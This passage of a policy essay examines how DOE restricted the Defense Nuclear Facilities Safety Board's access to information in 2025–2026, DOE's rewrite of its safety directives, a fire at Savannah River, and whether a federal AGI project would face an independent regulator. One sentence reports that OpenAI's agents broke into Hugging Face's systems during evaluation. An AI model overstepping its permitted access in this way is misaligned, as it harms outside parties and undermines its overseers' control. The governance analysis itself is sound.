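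The Board kept operating after it lost its quorum. Congress had allowed for this in the fiscal 2023 defense law, which lets a chairman keep using the Board's powers for a limited time in consultation with the remaining members. With only two members, the Board sent DOE its recommendation on the Los Alamos trucks in January 2024, and that August it announced a public hearing on aging buildings.

The next departure, that of acting chairman Thomas Summers, did more damage. His term ended in October 2025, and although the 1988 rules allowed him to stay until a successor arrived, he left, making Lee the only member. GAO had warned in September that a Board with one member would lose its ability to issue recommendations or hold hearings. Officials had also told the White House and Congress that they feared DOE would take the Board's technical letters less seriously.

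On October 17, as he prepared to leave, the Board sent DOE at least three letters. One reported the results of a formal investigation at Pantex, and another criticized fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada. In a third, the Board told Secretary of Energy Chris Wright that it expected DOE to keep cooperating fully (DNFSB 2025).

| Period | Members | Recommendations and hearings |
|---|---|---|
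| October 2023 – September 2024 | 2 | Still possible |
| September 2024 – January 2025 | 3 | Full powers, with a quorum |
| January – October 2025 | 2 | Still possible |
| From October 2025 | 1 | Not possible |

The same provision of the law authorizes the Board to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, so its subpoena power presumably lapsed too. The loss is serious when DOE is refusing requests, because a subpoena was the Board's only way to force a contractor to hand over a document.

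Lee has continued to write to the Secretary, set deadlines for reports and inform Congress. Staff work that never needed a vote of the members also continues. Engineers review designs and safety analyses and ask DOE for documents, and resident inspectors walk through the plants and write weekly reports. The staff cannot issue recommendations, so the Secretary no longer risks having to accept or reject one in public.

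Lee was still the only member in mid-July 2026. The president can end this situation by nominating people whom the Senate will confirm, or prolong it by doing nothing. The founding law sets no deadline for filling a seat, so a president can disable the Board's strongest power without asking Congress to repeal it.

The Board fell to one member when DOE's own supervision was also short-staffed. Congress had failed to pass a budget by October 1, 2025, and the NNSA sent most of its federal employees home without pay for the first time in recent history. Its contractors kept handling nuclear material during those weeks, supervised by the remaining federal staff and by inspectors from the DNFSB, which had just lost its acting chairman. The DNFSB (2026) told Wright that its own oversight had continued throughout.

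### How delays became refusals

The Board had trouble getting information before the formal denials. In a July 2025 letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, Summers and Lee asked Wright to brief them every six months on how DOE would keep its safety oversight adequate and independent while it cut and reorganized its workforce. They acknowledged that the law allows DOE to regulate itself. By January 2026, the first briefing was more than four months overdue and DOE had not scheduled it.

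One dispute concerned the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE) in Nevada. Scientists there use high explosives to compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction, which lets them study how it behaves without a nuclear test. NNSA leaders were considering an exemption from DOE's requirements for escape routes, automatic fire suppression and underground buildings, although the NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board tried for five months to discuss the matter with the NNSA. The Board told Congress in January 2026 that NNSA leaders had conditionally approved the exemption while its staff were waiting.

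The PULSE case resembles PF-4 in 2008, when NNSA managers approved a safety analysis even though its own figures were unsatisfactory. The Board responded to the PF-4 decision with a formal recommendation, which DOE accepted. The Board's staff could not get a meeting before the PULSE decision, and since October 2025 the Board has been unable to issue a recommendation about it.

DOE had also stopped making progress on Recommendation 2020-1, which concerned its nuclear safety requirements. The most important item it had promised was a new safety order, Order 421.1, which experts from industry, DOE and the Board had helped write. DOE was due to issue the order in December 2024, but in May 2025 it told the Board that it could not estimate a date until it better understood the changes taking place in the department.

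Even so, Lee wrote in January 2026 that the Secretary had not formally denied any request, and she thanked DOE's staff for their cooperation. DOE had also briefed the Board in September 2025 on safety controls at a Hanford evaporator, where an earthquake might lead to an explosion of radioactive waste. The written report, however, was late.

### The letter to Congress of July 10, 2026

Lee's next report was far harsher. Writing as the Board's only member, she told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history" (DNFSB, 2026). DOE had refused eight requests between January and June, several of them for information that the Board's staff had received for years.

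| Site | What DOE refused or withdrew | DOE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Managers' biweekly reports; schedules for safety analyses | Parts that DOE blacked out concerned other facilities |
| Nevada | Meetings and schedules of the council that plans subcritical experiments | An internal review; the schedule went beyond the Board's mission |
| Y-12 | The field office's weekly highlights | The reports contained deliberations before decisions |
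| Pantex | Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules | The documents were for internal use only |
| All NNSA sites | A regular call about safety and operations | The call was for the NNSA and its contractors |
| All NNSA sites | Planning meetings on buildings and equipment | The meetings came before decisions and mostly concerned other facilities |

Four of the eight refusals concerned Nevada. DOE resumed sending some of the Nevada reports in March, with passages blacked out. It also gave the Board the slides from the safety call, but Lee objected that they left out much of the discussion. The Board's staff had attended the planning meetings since the NNSA started them a decade earlier.

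Some of the refusals followed a memorandum of March 10, 2026, in which senior DOE leaders told staff how to deal with the Board. The DNFSB (2026) raised the memorandum and the unmet requests with Wright on April 29 and asked for a plan by May 30. Lee later told Congress that the memorandum contained claims and directions inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and that DOE employees were citing it as a reason to limit access further.

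DOE's refusal to give the Board the technical reviews supporting two exemptions at Pantex is the hardest to defend. The NNSA had permanently exempted a storage area called Zone 4 and a project for handling nuclear material from the requirement for an approved safety analysis in Part 830, DOE's most basic nuclear safety regulation. DOE could not plausibly claim that the subject lay outside the Board's remit, and the law does not list "internal purposes" among the grounds for refusal.

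DOE's position is stronger on some of the Nevada papers. Some of the site's work is unrelated to defense nuclear facilities, and the Board has no right to information about it. DOE's refusal to share the experiment schedule also somewhat resembles the legal ground for denying access to a person who does not need the information. But the schedule covered plutonium experiments in facilities under the Board's oversight, and the law refers to information that the Board, rather than DOE, considers necessary.

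Lee also listed requests that DOE had neither granted nor refused. She called them "constructive denials," because a long enough delay has the same effect as a refusal. They included:

- a draft plan to speed up the production of plutonium pits, which was to consider reducing safety requirements and reevaluating controls against criticality accidents
- draft changes to Part 835, the regulation that protects DOE's workers from radiation
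- DOE's annual report on criticality safety, due in January 2026
- its annual report on protecting tritium workers at Savannah River, which the Board had requested after DOE rejected the 2019 recommendation
- its answer to the formal investigation at Pantex, which had followed workers' complaints about how the plant checks the quality of components that keep warheads safe during assembly and dismantling

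The missing tritium report shows how little the Board could do after DOE rejected a recommendation. If DOE had accepted, it would have owed the Board a plan with dates. Without that plan, the Board used its power to demand information and required the report instead. Once DOE stopped sending it, the Board had neither the plan nor the report.

The refusals had already stopped some safety work. Lee wrote that the staff could not complete a review of electrical testers at Pantex. These testers must not send stray current into a nuclear explosive. The staff also had not seen many of the safety directives and regulations that DOE was rewriting. Lee noted that production was increasing considerably at the same time.

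Wright had not answered the April letter by July 10. DOE did not immediately respond when a reporter asked about the July letter, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). The best available account of DOE's position is therefore the reasons its staff gave for each refusal, as reported in the Board's letter. DOE might have explained itself more persuasively. DOE sent Congress its annual report on its dealings with the Board in May, but that report, Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), covers a year that ended in September 2025, before the first of the eight refusals.

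The dispute over Nevada was still going on in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) wrote about the missing reports, schedules and databases in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

The 2026 restrictions were in some ways narrower than Order 140.1, because DOE still let inspectors into the plants and answered some requests. But in 2018 the Board could question DOE officials at public hearings, and Congress changed the law in less than two years. In 2026 the law already supported the Board's position. Congress could hold hearings, withhold money or refuse to confirm DOE's nominees, but stronger wording in the law would not make a Secretary comply.

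### Project Velocity

During the same months, DOE was rewriting its own safety rules under Project Velocity, an effort that dates to a memorandum of October 17, 2025. In May 2026, Mark Davis, a deputy director of Los Alamos, told the county council that DOE was reviewing roughly 80 internal orders on safety, construction and oversight, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026).

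On August 13 DOE announced that it had revised 46 directives and canceled four. Because these were internal directives, it did not have to notify the public first. In May DOE had also used a fast procedure to add expiry dates to several of its formal regulations.

The NNSA bases its case on its production schedule. Congress has required it to be able to make 80 plutonium pits a year by 2030, a date the NNSA has acknowledged it will miss. It is also refurbishing several types of warhead and replacing buildings from the 1940s and 1950s. Davis said the aim was to deliver what the country needs "more efficiently and effectively" and at a reasonable cost.

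Old rules can also make work less safe. If an order on purchasing or construction delays a new building by years, workers spend those years in the old one, as Savannah River's tritium workers were doing in 2020.

The Department of Energy's (DOE) *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) argues that Congress, GAO and the National Academies had criticized the complexity of DOE's directives for more than three decades. The claim is fair. In 2014, for example, an expert panel set up by Congress concluded that DOE's supervision of the laboratories was expensive and focused too much on paperwork. DOE also promised to keep strong protections for workers, the public and the environment.

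In a letter of November 20, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, two senior Democrats responsible for DOE's budget, asked DOE's acting inspector general to investigate the changes. They feared that the changes would weaken safety protections, end standardized reporting of incidents and injuries, and abolish formal ways of settling disputes. They asked whether DOE had analyzed the risks beforehand, whether cutting costs was the main reason, and whether contractors had drafted any of the new wording.

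DOE's announcement only partly answers the question about contractors. The department said it worked with "laboratory leaders and subject matter experts." Most laboratory directors work for the companies and universities that DOE pays to run the sites, so the organizations that must follow the rules helped review them. Regulators commonly consult the companies they regulate, and engineers at the sites know which rules waste time. But in most industries the public can see and comment on proposed rules before they take effect.

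The Board could have supplied some of the missing scrutiny. On March 17, it wrote to Wright that recent changes in how DOE handled revisions had left the Board unable to say which safety standards it would review that year (DNFSB, 2026). It asked for a briefing on every revision affecting defense nuclear facilities and urged DOE to keep its Review and Comment process, which lets experts across the department and at the Board see drafts before they become final. DOE missed the April 16 deadline for an answer.

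Critics connected the two disputes. The Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes the expansion of pit production, described the Board as "kept in the dark" while the administration loosened safety rules (press release, Los Alamos Study Group's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026)). DOE has not explained why simplifying its directives required leaving the Board out. The 2022 memorandum gave the Board's staff a role in drafting them, and the staff had already helped with Order 421.1, which was supposed to make the rules clearer and quicker to apply. DOE left that order unfinished while it revised dozens of others.

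It is too early to say whether the revised directives have made the plants more dangerous. Many of the changes may be harmless, and some may be overdue. A fair test would compare accidents, near misses and radiation doses before and after August 2026. If Murray and Kaptur are right about the end of standardized reporting, DOE will have made that comparison much harder.

### The fire of October 28, 2026

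A fire at Savannah River that autumn showed what the Board's staff could still contribute. It broke out in a shielded enclosure at the Savannah River National Laboratory, where workers use remote tools to recover plutonium-244, a rare isotope, from material about 50 years old. The site declared an emergency at 5:39 p.m. and restricted road, rail and air traffic, as Associated Press' *Fire at South Carolina national lab* (2026) reported that night.

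The first accounts conflicted. In *Emergency response triggered at US Department of Energy industrial complex near Aiken*, Sen quoted a dispatch that referred to an unfiltered release of radioactive material at ground level. The site said that nobody had reported contamination outside the affected building. Later tests on the workers found no contamination.

The Board's report on the fire was a single page. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* gives its main findings:

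- Workers were removing residue from filters when it reacted and caught fire. They had done this before with small amounts but were now using "orders of magnitude greater quantities."
- The extinguisher, which used halon gas, did not put out the fire. It also released halon into the room, and a worker suffered irritated skin and eyes and brief shortness of breath.
- The fire burned for 45 minutes. Some emergency responders could not get through security at first because their badges lacked the right markings.

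Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes nuclear operators, called the fire "a chain of errors" that could have ended much worse. The NNSA said the public had never been at risk and that it was reviewing its emergency plans. Both may be right, since nobody was seriously hurt but the fire got past one of the defenses meant to stop it.

The site's early statements disclosed only that there had been a fire and that it was out. The public learned of the failed extinguisher, the larger quantity of material and the delay at the gate from the Board's report. Tom Clements, who runs a local watchdog group, called on DOE to publish its own findings promptly.

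Inspectors had also recorded fire protection problems earlier in the year. At the same Savannah River laboratory, site staff found that the removal of ceiling tiles during a workshop renovation had compromised a safety system (DNFSB's *Savannah River Site Activity Report for Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026)). In June the inspectors at Los Alamos challenged managers over changes to work in PF-4's glove boxes. Most of those boxes lack the automatic fire suppression that DOE's standards call for. Since about 2017 the laboratory has used detailed studies of each fire hazard to justify other precautions, but some of the recent changes had not been properly studied, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026).

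The Los Alamos inspectors raised their concern before any fire, when a warning is most useful, while the staff at Savannah River could only explain the accident afterward. In earlier years the Board might have combined such findings into a recommendation on fire protection across the complex, which the Secretary would have had to answer. In 2026 DOE could decline to act on the inspectors' reports without giving a reason.

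Nothing published about the fire links it to Project Velocity or to the restrictions on access. A safety review should catch such an increase in quantity, whatever the paperwork rules, and DOE's own reviewers had the first opportunity to do so.

### Changes at the NRC since 2025

The NRC, the usual model of an independent regulator, has also come under closer presidential control. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. In May he told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of the grounds for removal in the 1974 Act. The NRC remains far more powerful than the Board because it keeps its binding powers over operators, but its commissioners now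 have reason to fear for their jobs if they displease the president. If Congress gave the weapons plants to the NRC today, it could stop production, but a president who wanted the warheads would have more influence over it than in the 1990s, when DOE considered the idea.

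## Whether a defense-run AGI program would have an independent regulator

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and since 2024 some writers and one congressional commission have called for the US government to run its own project. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, which gave rise to the nuclear weapons complex and its practice of self-regulation.

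The US government had not announced an AGI project by early December 2026. It could have started one in secret, as it did with the atomic bomb, but there is no public evidence of one. The claim that such a project would have no independent regulator is therefore a prediction, based mostly on the wording of existing laws.

### Proposals for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put forward an early version of the idea in "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that it was "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

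The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, contains the most official proposal. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating," which requires suppliers to fill the government's orders first. The recommendation did not name an agency to run the program, and neither measure dealt with safety.

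Later writers have disagreed about the form government involvement should take. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues on security grounds for deeper involvement, claiming that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading laboratories. An article in Lawfare prefers the Apollo program as a model because it drew on more of society. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, October 2026) calls for outright public ownership. President Trump had said that June that he was open to the government owning part of the companies (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026).

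Others oppose a national project altogether. Adam Thierer rejected government control or ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse than several because it would concentrate power.

### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

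The executive order that created the Genesis Mission, the federal program most easily mistaken for an AGI project, describes a science program. President Trump issued the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on November 24, 2025. It compares the program's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's and puts DOE in charge. DOE is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train models for particular scientific fields, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The initial subjects include fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The Department of Energy (2025) said the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

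*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects under the mission by July 2026. AI developers have since promised computing time worth $2.4 billion, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

The executive order has detailed rules on classification, cybersecurity and the vetting of users, but it does not appoint anyone outside the program to review the safety of the AI systems. DOE must report to the president every year on six subjects, including computing capacity, scientific results and partnerships with companies, but not AI safety. Outside review matters less for a model that designs battery materials than it would for AGI, but the order shows what the government included when it set up a large AI program quickly.

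The NNSA handles the classified side of Genesis. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, described his job as running "the dark side" of the program, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency has approved its first cloud system for secret and restricted data and will use it for Genesis with Amazon Web Services. It also gave Amazon $10 million from the weapons budget for a pilot to test basic AI concepts in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. This work does not amount to building AGI, and Williams said that industry now sets the pace, but the NNSA already has contracts, cleared staff and secure computing that a defense-run project could use.

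In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force." The name refers to AI in general, which his administration now calls "superintelligence." The group coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others, and its four leaders include the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026) notes that the announcement left the group's oversight powers unclear. The group answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп оголосив про створення у США Сил суперінтелекту*, so it would not be independent of a project the president wanted.

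### The argument and where it comes from

The argument from the weapons plants to AGI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A defense or energy agency would run a national AGI project.
2. AI safety rules apply only to private developers, or they exempt national security work.
3. Secrecy would keep outside reviewers away.
4. The agency would therefore judge the safety of its own work, as DOE does at its weapons plants.

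Nobody appears to have published the full argument, but two writers supply much of it. In the law review article *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) argues that federal agencies decide for themselves whether their research poses an acceptable risk of catastrophe. He traces DOE's self-regulation to the AEC and the 1974 Act, and writes that it "has worked poorly." He proposes letting courts hear lawsuits against such research, but does not discuss AI.

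In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a government AGI project safer, without endorsing one. She would model its oversight on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but wants Congress to give the new board binding power. She does not go into the existing Board's history, which is the best evidence for giving the new one that power.

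### Which agency would run the project

The first premise is plausible but uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three forms a national project could take: nationalized companies, a separate government project, or a public-private partnership. If the government only bought shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies would remain private and the laws on private developers would still apply to them.

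The argument depends mainly on whether a federal agency operates the project, not on whether the project is military. NASA, the civilian agency that ran Apollo, launches spacecraft with plutonium power supplies. Johnson describes their safety as another case of self-regulation, although NASA needs the president's approval for each launch. An AGI project modeled on Apollo could have the same problem.

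Giving the project to DOE would not put it under the Board's oversight either, because a data center handles no nuclear material. The Board's staff could question the use of an AI system to control equipment in a plutonium building, but not the system's training.

### What existing AI rules cover

The second premise is well supported, because none of the main legal texts would give an outside body binding power over the safety of a classified federal project.

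| Text | Whom it covers | Effect on a classified federal AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU, with an exclusion for military, defense and national security uses | None, unless the system also had civilian uses in the EU |
| Office of Management and Budget guidance (April 2025) | Federal agencies' use of AI, except in national security systems | None |
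| California's frontier-AI law (2025) | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | None on the agency; some on a contractor |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The six companies that signed it | None on the agency; voluntary for a contractor |

The EU AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," whoever develops them. A developer that later offers such a system for civilian use in the EU must comply with the Act.

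The Office of Management and Budget's guidance would not bind an AGI project much, even if the project were unclassified. In the terms of the nuclear debate, it is self-regulation, because each agency is responsible for its own compliance and its chief AI officer can waive the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. The separate framework that the Biden administration issued for national security systems in October 2024 is also self-regulation, with a similar power to waive safeguards.

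Panamericana's *Trump crea la "Fuerza de la Superinteligencia"* reports that under the accord, the companies promised internal controls on their models, risk assessments and outside reviews. Townhall reports that they also agreed to let third-party evaluators work inside their laboratories. The Townhall columnist argues that, without a new agency, these evaluators could also check whether the companies keep a further pledge to use most of their computing power to serve the public. The evaluators may well see more than an occasional inspector would, but nobody outside a company can order it to act on what they find, so their oversight is at best advisory. The president also signed the accord, but it does not commit any federal agency to admit evaluators to its own projects.

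### Why state laws could not fill the gap

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable ("frontier") AI models. California's requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's takes effect in January 2027. These laws are the closest the United States has to binding safety rules for AGI developers, though none creates a licensing system like the NRC's.

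None of these states could enforce its law against a federal agency, even if it reworded the law to cover "government developers." The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state may not regulate federal operations unless Congress clearly allows it. Sovereign immunity also protects the agency from fines unless Congress waives that immunity, as it did for hazardous waste in 1992.

States can generally apply ordinary laws to private companies working for the federal government, as long as those laws do not conflict with federal law or single out federal contractors. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington workers' compensation law because it applied only to federal contract workers at Hanford. California's AI law treats all large developers alike, so it could in principle bind a company building AGI for the Pentagon.

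But California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If the contract forbade the company to tell outsiders about accidents, the company could stop reporting them to the state. The federal agency would then decide, through the contract it wrote, how far the state's rule applied. Section 110 of the Atomic Energy Act had a similar effect when it freed DuPont and Dow from licensing for their work for the AEC.

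### Whether secrecy would shut reviewers out

The third premise is the weakest as it stands. The Board's inspectors and the NRC's staff already handle sensitive defense work. When DOE refused the Board's requests in 2026, it did not claim that the Board's staff lacked clearances. Managers can exclude reviewers without invoking secrecy, and a law requiring access could let reviewers into secret programs.

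Secrecy could do more harm in an AGI project than at a weapons plant, because a dangerous result in an AI training run might leave no trace outside the building. Neighbors can sometimes detect a leak from a plutonium plant with their own instruments, and states can sample the groundwater. The Pentagon also runs its most sensitive work as special access programs, which admit only people on an approved list. For a few of these, the Secretary of Defense can limit reports to the leaders of the congressional defense committees.

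A more accurate premise would be that no law requires an agency to admit outside safety reviewers to an AGI project, and the conclusion still follows. As the law stood in December 2026, the agency running the project would make the final decisions on safety, subject only to the president, Congress and any review it chose to accept.

### Private laboratories have no licensing regulator either

Critics can object that a government project would have no regulator to escape, because private AGI developers do not need a license now. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the country has no binding federal safety rules for frontier models. Two companion bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would halt work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was in place. Both were still in committee after the November 2026 elections.

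Commercial AI has no equivalent of the NRC for a defense project to avoid, which is an important difference from 1974. But private developers face other pressures. States can fine them, people they harm can sue them, and their employees can speak publicly. Townhall reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter in 2026 urging the industry to "pace the frontier." Staff on a classified project could lose their clearances or face prosecution for disclosing the details behind such a warning.

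The comparison with 1974 will become closer if Congress creates an AI regulator. The law's drafters would have to decide whether a "developer" includes a federal agency and its contractors. The AEC's exemption in the 1954 Act began with such a definition and continued after the agency was abolished.

### Congress could legislate first

No AGI project has a long-standing exemption from regulation, so Congress could assign one a regulator when funding it. Legislation is more likely than it was a year ago. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin gives the Democrats at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the elections. Some Republican senators also favor action on AI. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

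Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Wiblin's figures, at least 11 senators and up to 40 representatives from outside the Democratic party would have to join, which he expects to be very hard. He thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and compulsory incident reports to Congress, are more likely to pass, as are provisions attached to must-pass bills. Congress created the Board through such a provision.

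The history of the weapons plants suggests that the hardest part of creating a regulator would be deciding whether its powers should be advisory or binding. In 1988 the Senate Armed Services Committee supported outside oversight but would not let it interfere with production. A president who believed he was racing China to AGI would have the same reason to resist a binding regulator, and he could veto a bill that created one. Congress has more influence before a project starts, because it can refuse to fund a project that has no regulator. It would lose some of that influence if the president began the work with money already available to the Pentagon or DOE.

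### Inspectors general and committees already oversee secret programs

Secret programs have overseers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Pentagon's inspector general can demand records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers, and that GAO audits federal programs, including partnerships with companies. Inspectors general may also report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety," which could cover an AI catastrophe. An AGI project would therefore start with more outside scrutiny than the weapons plants had in the 1950s.

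These bodies investigate and report, but they cannot refuse permission for a training run. GAO had accurately described DOE's safety problems since 1981, but the P-reactor was still restarted in 1988. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that inspectors general or GAO have the technical knowledge to test an AGI project's safety claims. She suggests a special inspector general with that expertise, like those Congress set up for Afghanistan's reconstruction and the 2008 bank bailout.

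Inspectors general are also less independent than their powers suggest. The Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, though he must tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of the Defense and Energy departments, among others. The president cannot dismiss congressional committees, and they can cut off funding, but their attention to the weapons plants faded within a few years of the 1989 hearings.

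### AI hazards are not like radiation

*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) argues that the analogy between AI and atomic fission breaks down quickly, although Poneman thinks institutions left over from the Manhattan Project could help with AI. Plutonium stays where someone puts it, and engineers can calculate how much will start a chain reaction. A thief can copy an AI model, and a model with network access can act far from the building that houses it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

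The bigger difficulty for a regulator is the lack of a safety standard for AI. DOE had a dose guideline for accidents, and the NRC expects a reactor design to keep the frequency of a large core meltdown below once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that AI has no comparable measure and that nobody can yet make a full safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for models much more advanced than today's. DOE failed to enforce standards it already had, so its record is weak evidence about a field that has none.

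Yet the conflict of interest does not depend on the type of hazard, as another DOE case shows. In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a particle collider that critics feared could in theory create "strange matter" able to destroy the Earth. According to Johnson, the laboratory commissioned a safety report from physicists. Using one of their models, the physicists could only rule out a risk above one in 10,000, which the report called "a comfortable margin of error." With more than seven billion people on Earth, that risk would equal over 700,000 expected deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency often uses a threshold of one in a million for a single death when it regulates other people's activities.

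After a critic objected, the physicists tightened the limit to one in 100,000 and withdrew their reassuring words. All of them either planned to take part in the collider's research or wanted its results. Lawsuits filed in 1999 and 2000 produced no ruling on whether the risk was acceptable, and the government invoked sovereign immunity in one. The true risk may have been zero, and Johnson does not claim it was high. But DOE's own laboratory decided what chance of a global catastrophe was acceptable, when the science was disputed and no accident record existed. An AGI project would face a decision more like this one than like any made at Rocky Flats.

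### A single project might be safer

Government control could also reduce the danger. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* argues that fewer independent developers working at extreme speed would mean fewer chances for an AI system to go wrong or fall into the wrong hands. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one project could set a single threshold for pausing, without fear that a less careful American rival would overtake it.

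This is a good argument for having fewer competitors, but it does not show that the remaining project could safely regulate itself. Savannah River had no commercial rival, yet its managers put production ahead of safety to meet the government's schedule. Forethought says it is unclear whether a single Western project would speed up or slow down the race with China.

The naval reactors program remains the best evidence that self-regulation could work. An AGI project could also keep a director in place for many years and hire expert staff. It would have more trouble matching the Navy's few, well-understood reactor designs or its decades of operating experience, because each new model may behave in ways its developers did not expect.

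### What a statute would need to settle

A law that gave a federal AGI project an independent regulator would need to explicitly cover federal agencies and their contractors, including work under classified contracts, and waive sovereign immunity for any fines. Otherwise a court would probably read an ambiguous word such as "person" in the government's favor, as the Supreme Court did in the Ohio case.

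It would then have to say which decisions need approval. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes requiring approval from a board of technical experts at each major step: before training a new model, after the main phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more data or computing power. The project's staff would have to make a safety case each time, and the riskiest steps would need more than a simple majority of the board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's 1991 veto over restarting Rocky Flats is a precedent.

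The board in her proposal is not independent enough, because she counts it as part of the project's leadership. Members who share responsibility for delivering AGI might come to see a delay as their own failure. It would be better to have a regulator outside the agency that runs the project, with its own budget.

A president would probably insist on a way to overrule the regulator in an emergency. The one-year exemptions in Senator Glenn's 1987 bill may be too long for AI, since a project could train and deploy a model within months. A statute could make each exemption expire after a few weeks unless the president renewed it and told Congress why.

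To guarantee access, the law would need to penalize refusal. The Board had a legal right to access in 2026, but DOE could refuse its requests without penalty. If the AGI project needed the regulator's approval to continue, the law could suspend that approval whenever the agency withheld documents. Delays in providing documents would then hurt the project instead of the reviewers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving board members the same access to data centers, information and staff that on-site contractors have.

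The regulator would also need staff with security clearances, and the operating agency should not control those clearances. If the agency decided who had a clearance and a need to know, it could keep out anyone it disliked. Another agency could grant the clearances by a fixed deadline, and the statute could declare that the regulator's technical staff have a need to know everything relevant to safety.

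Finding the right people would be harder. Many of the best-qualified researchers might already be working on the project. General expertise in AI is not enough. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from independent safety organizations and from people who test defense technology.

Finally, the regulator must keep its powers when seats are empty, unlike the Board. The law could let members stay until their successors arrive, as the Board's members could before 2020, and name senior staff to fill in temporarily. Vacancies on the Board make DOE's work easier, but if the regulator had binding power and the project could not train its next model without its approval, a president who wanted AGI quickly would have to fill the seats. The president might choose people who would approve anything,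 and the dismissal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 suggests that fixed terms would not fully protect members who refused.
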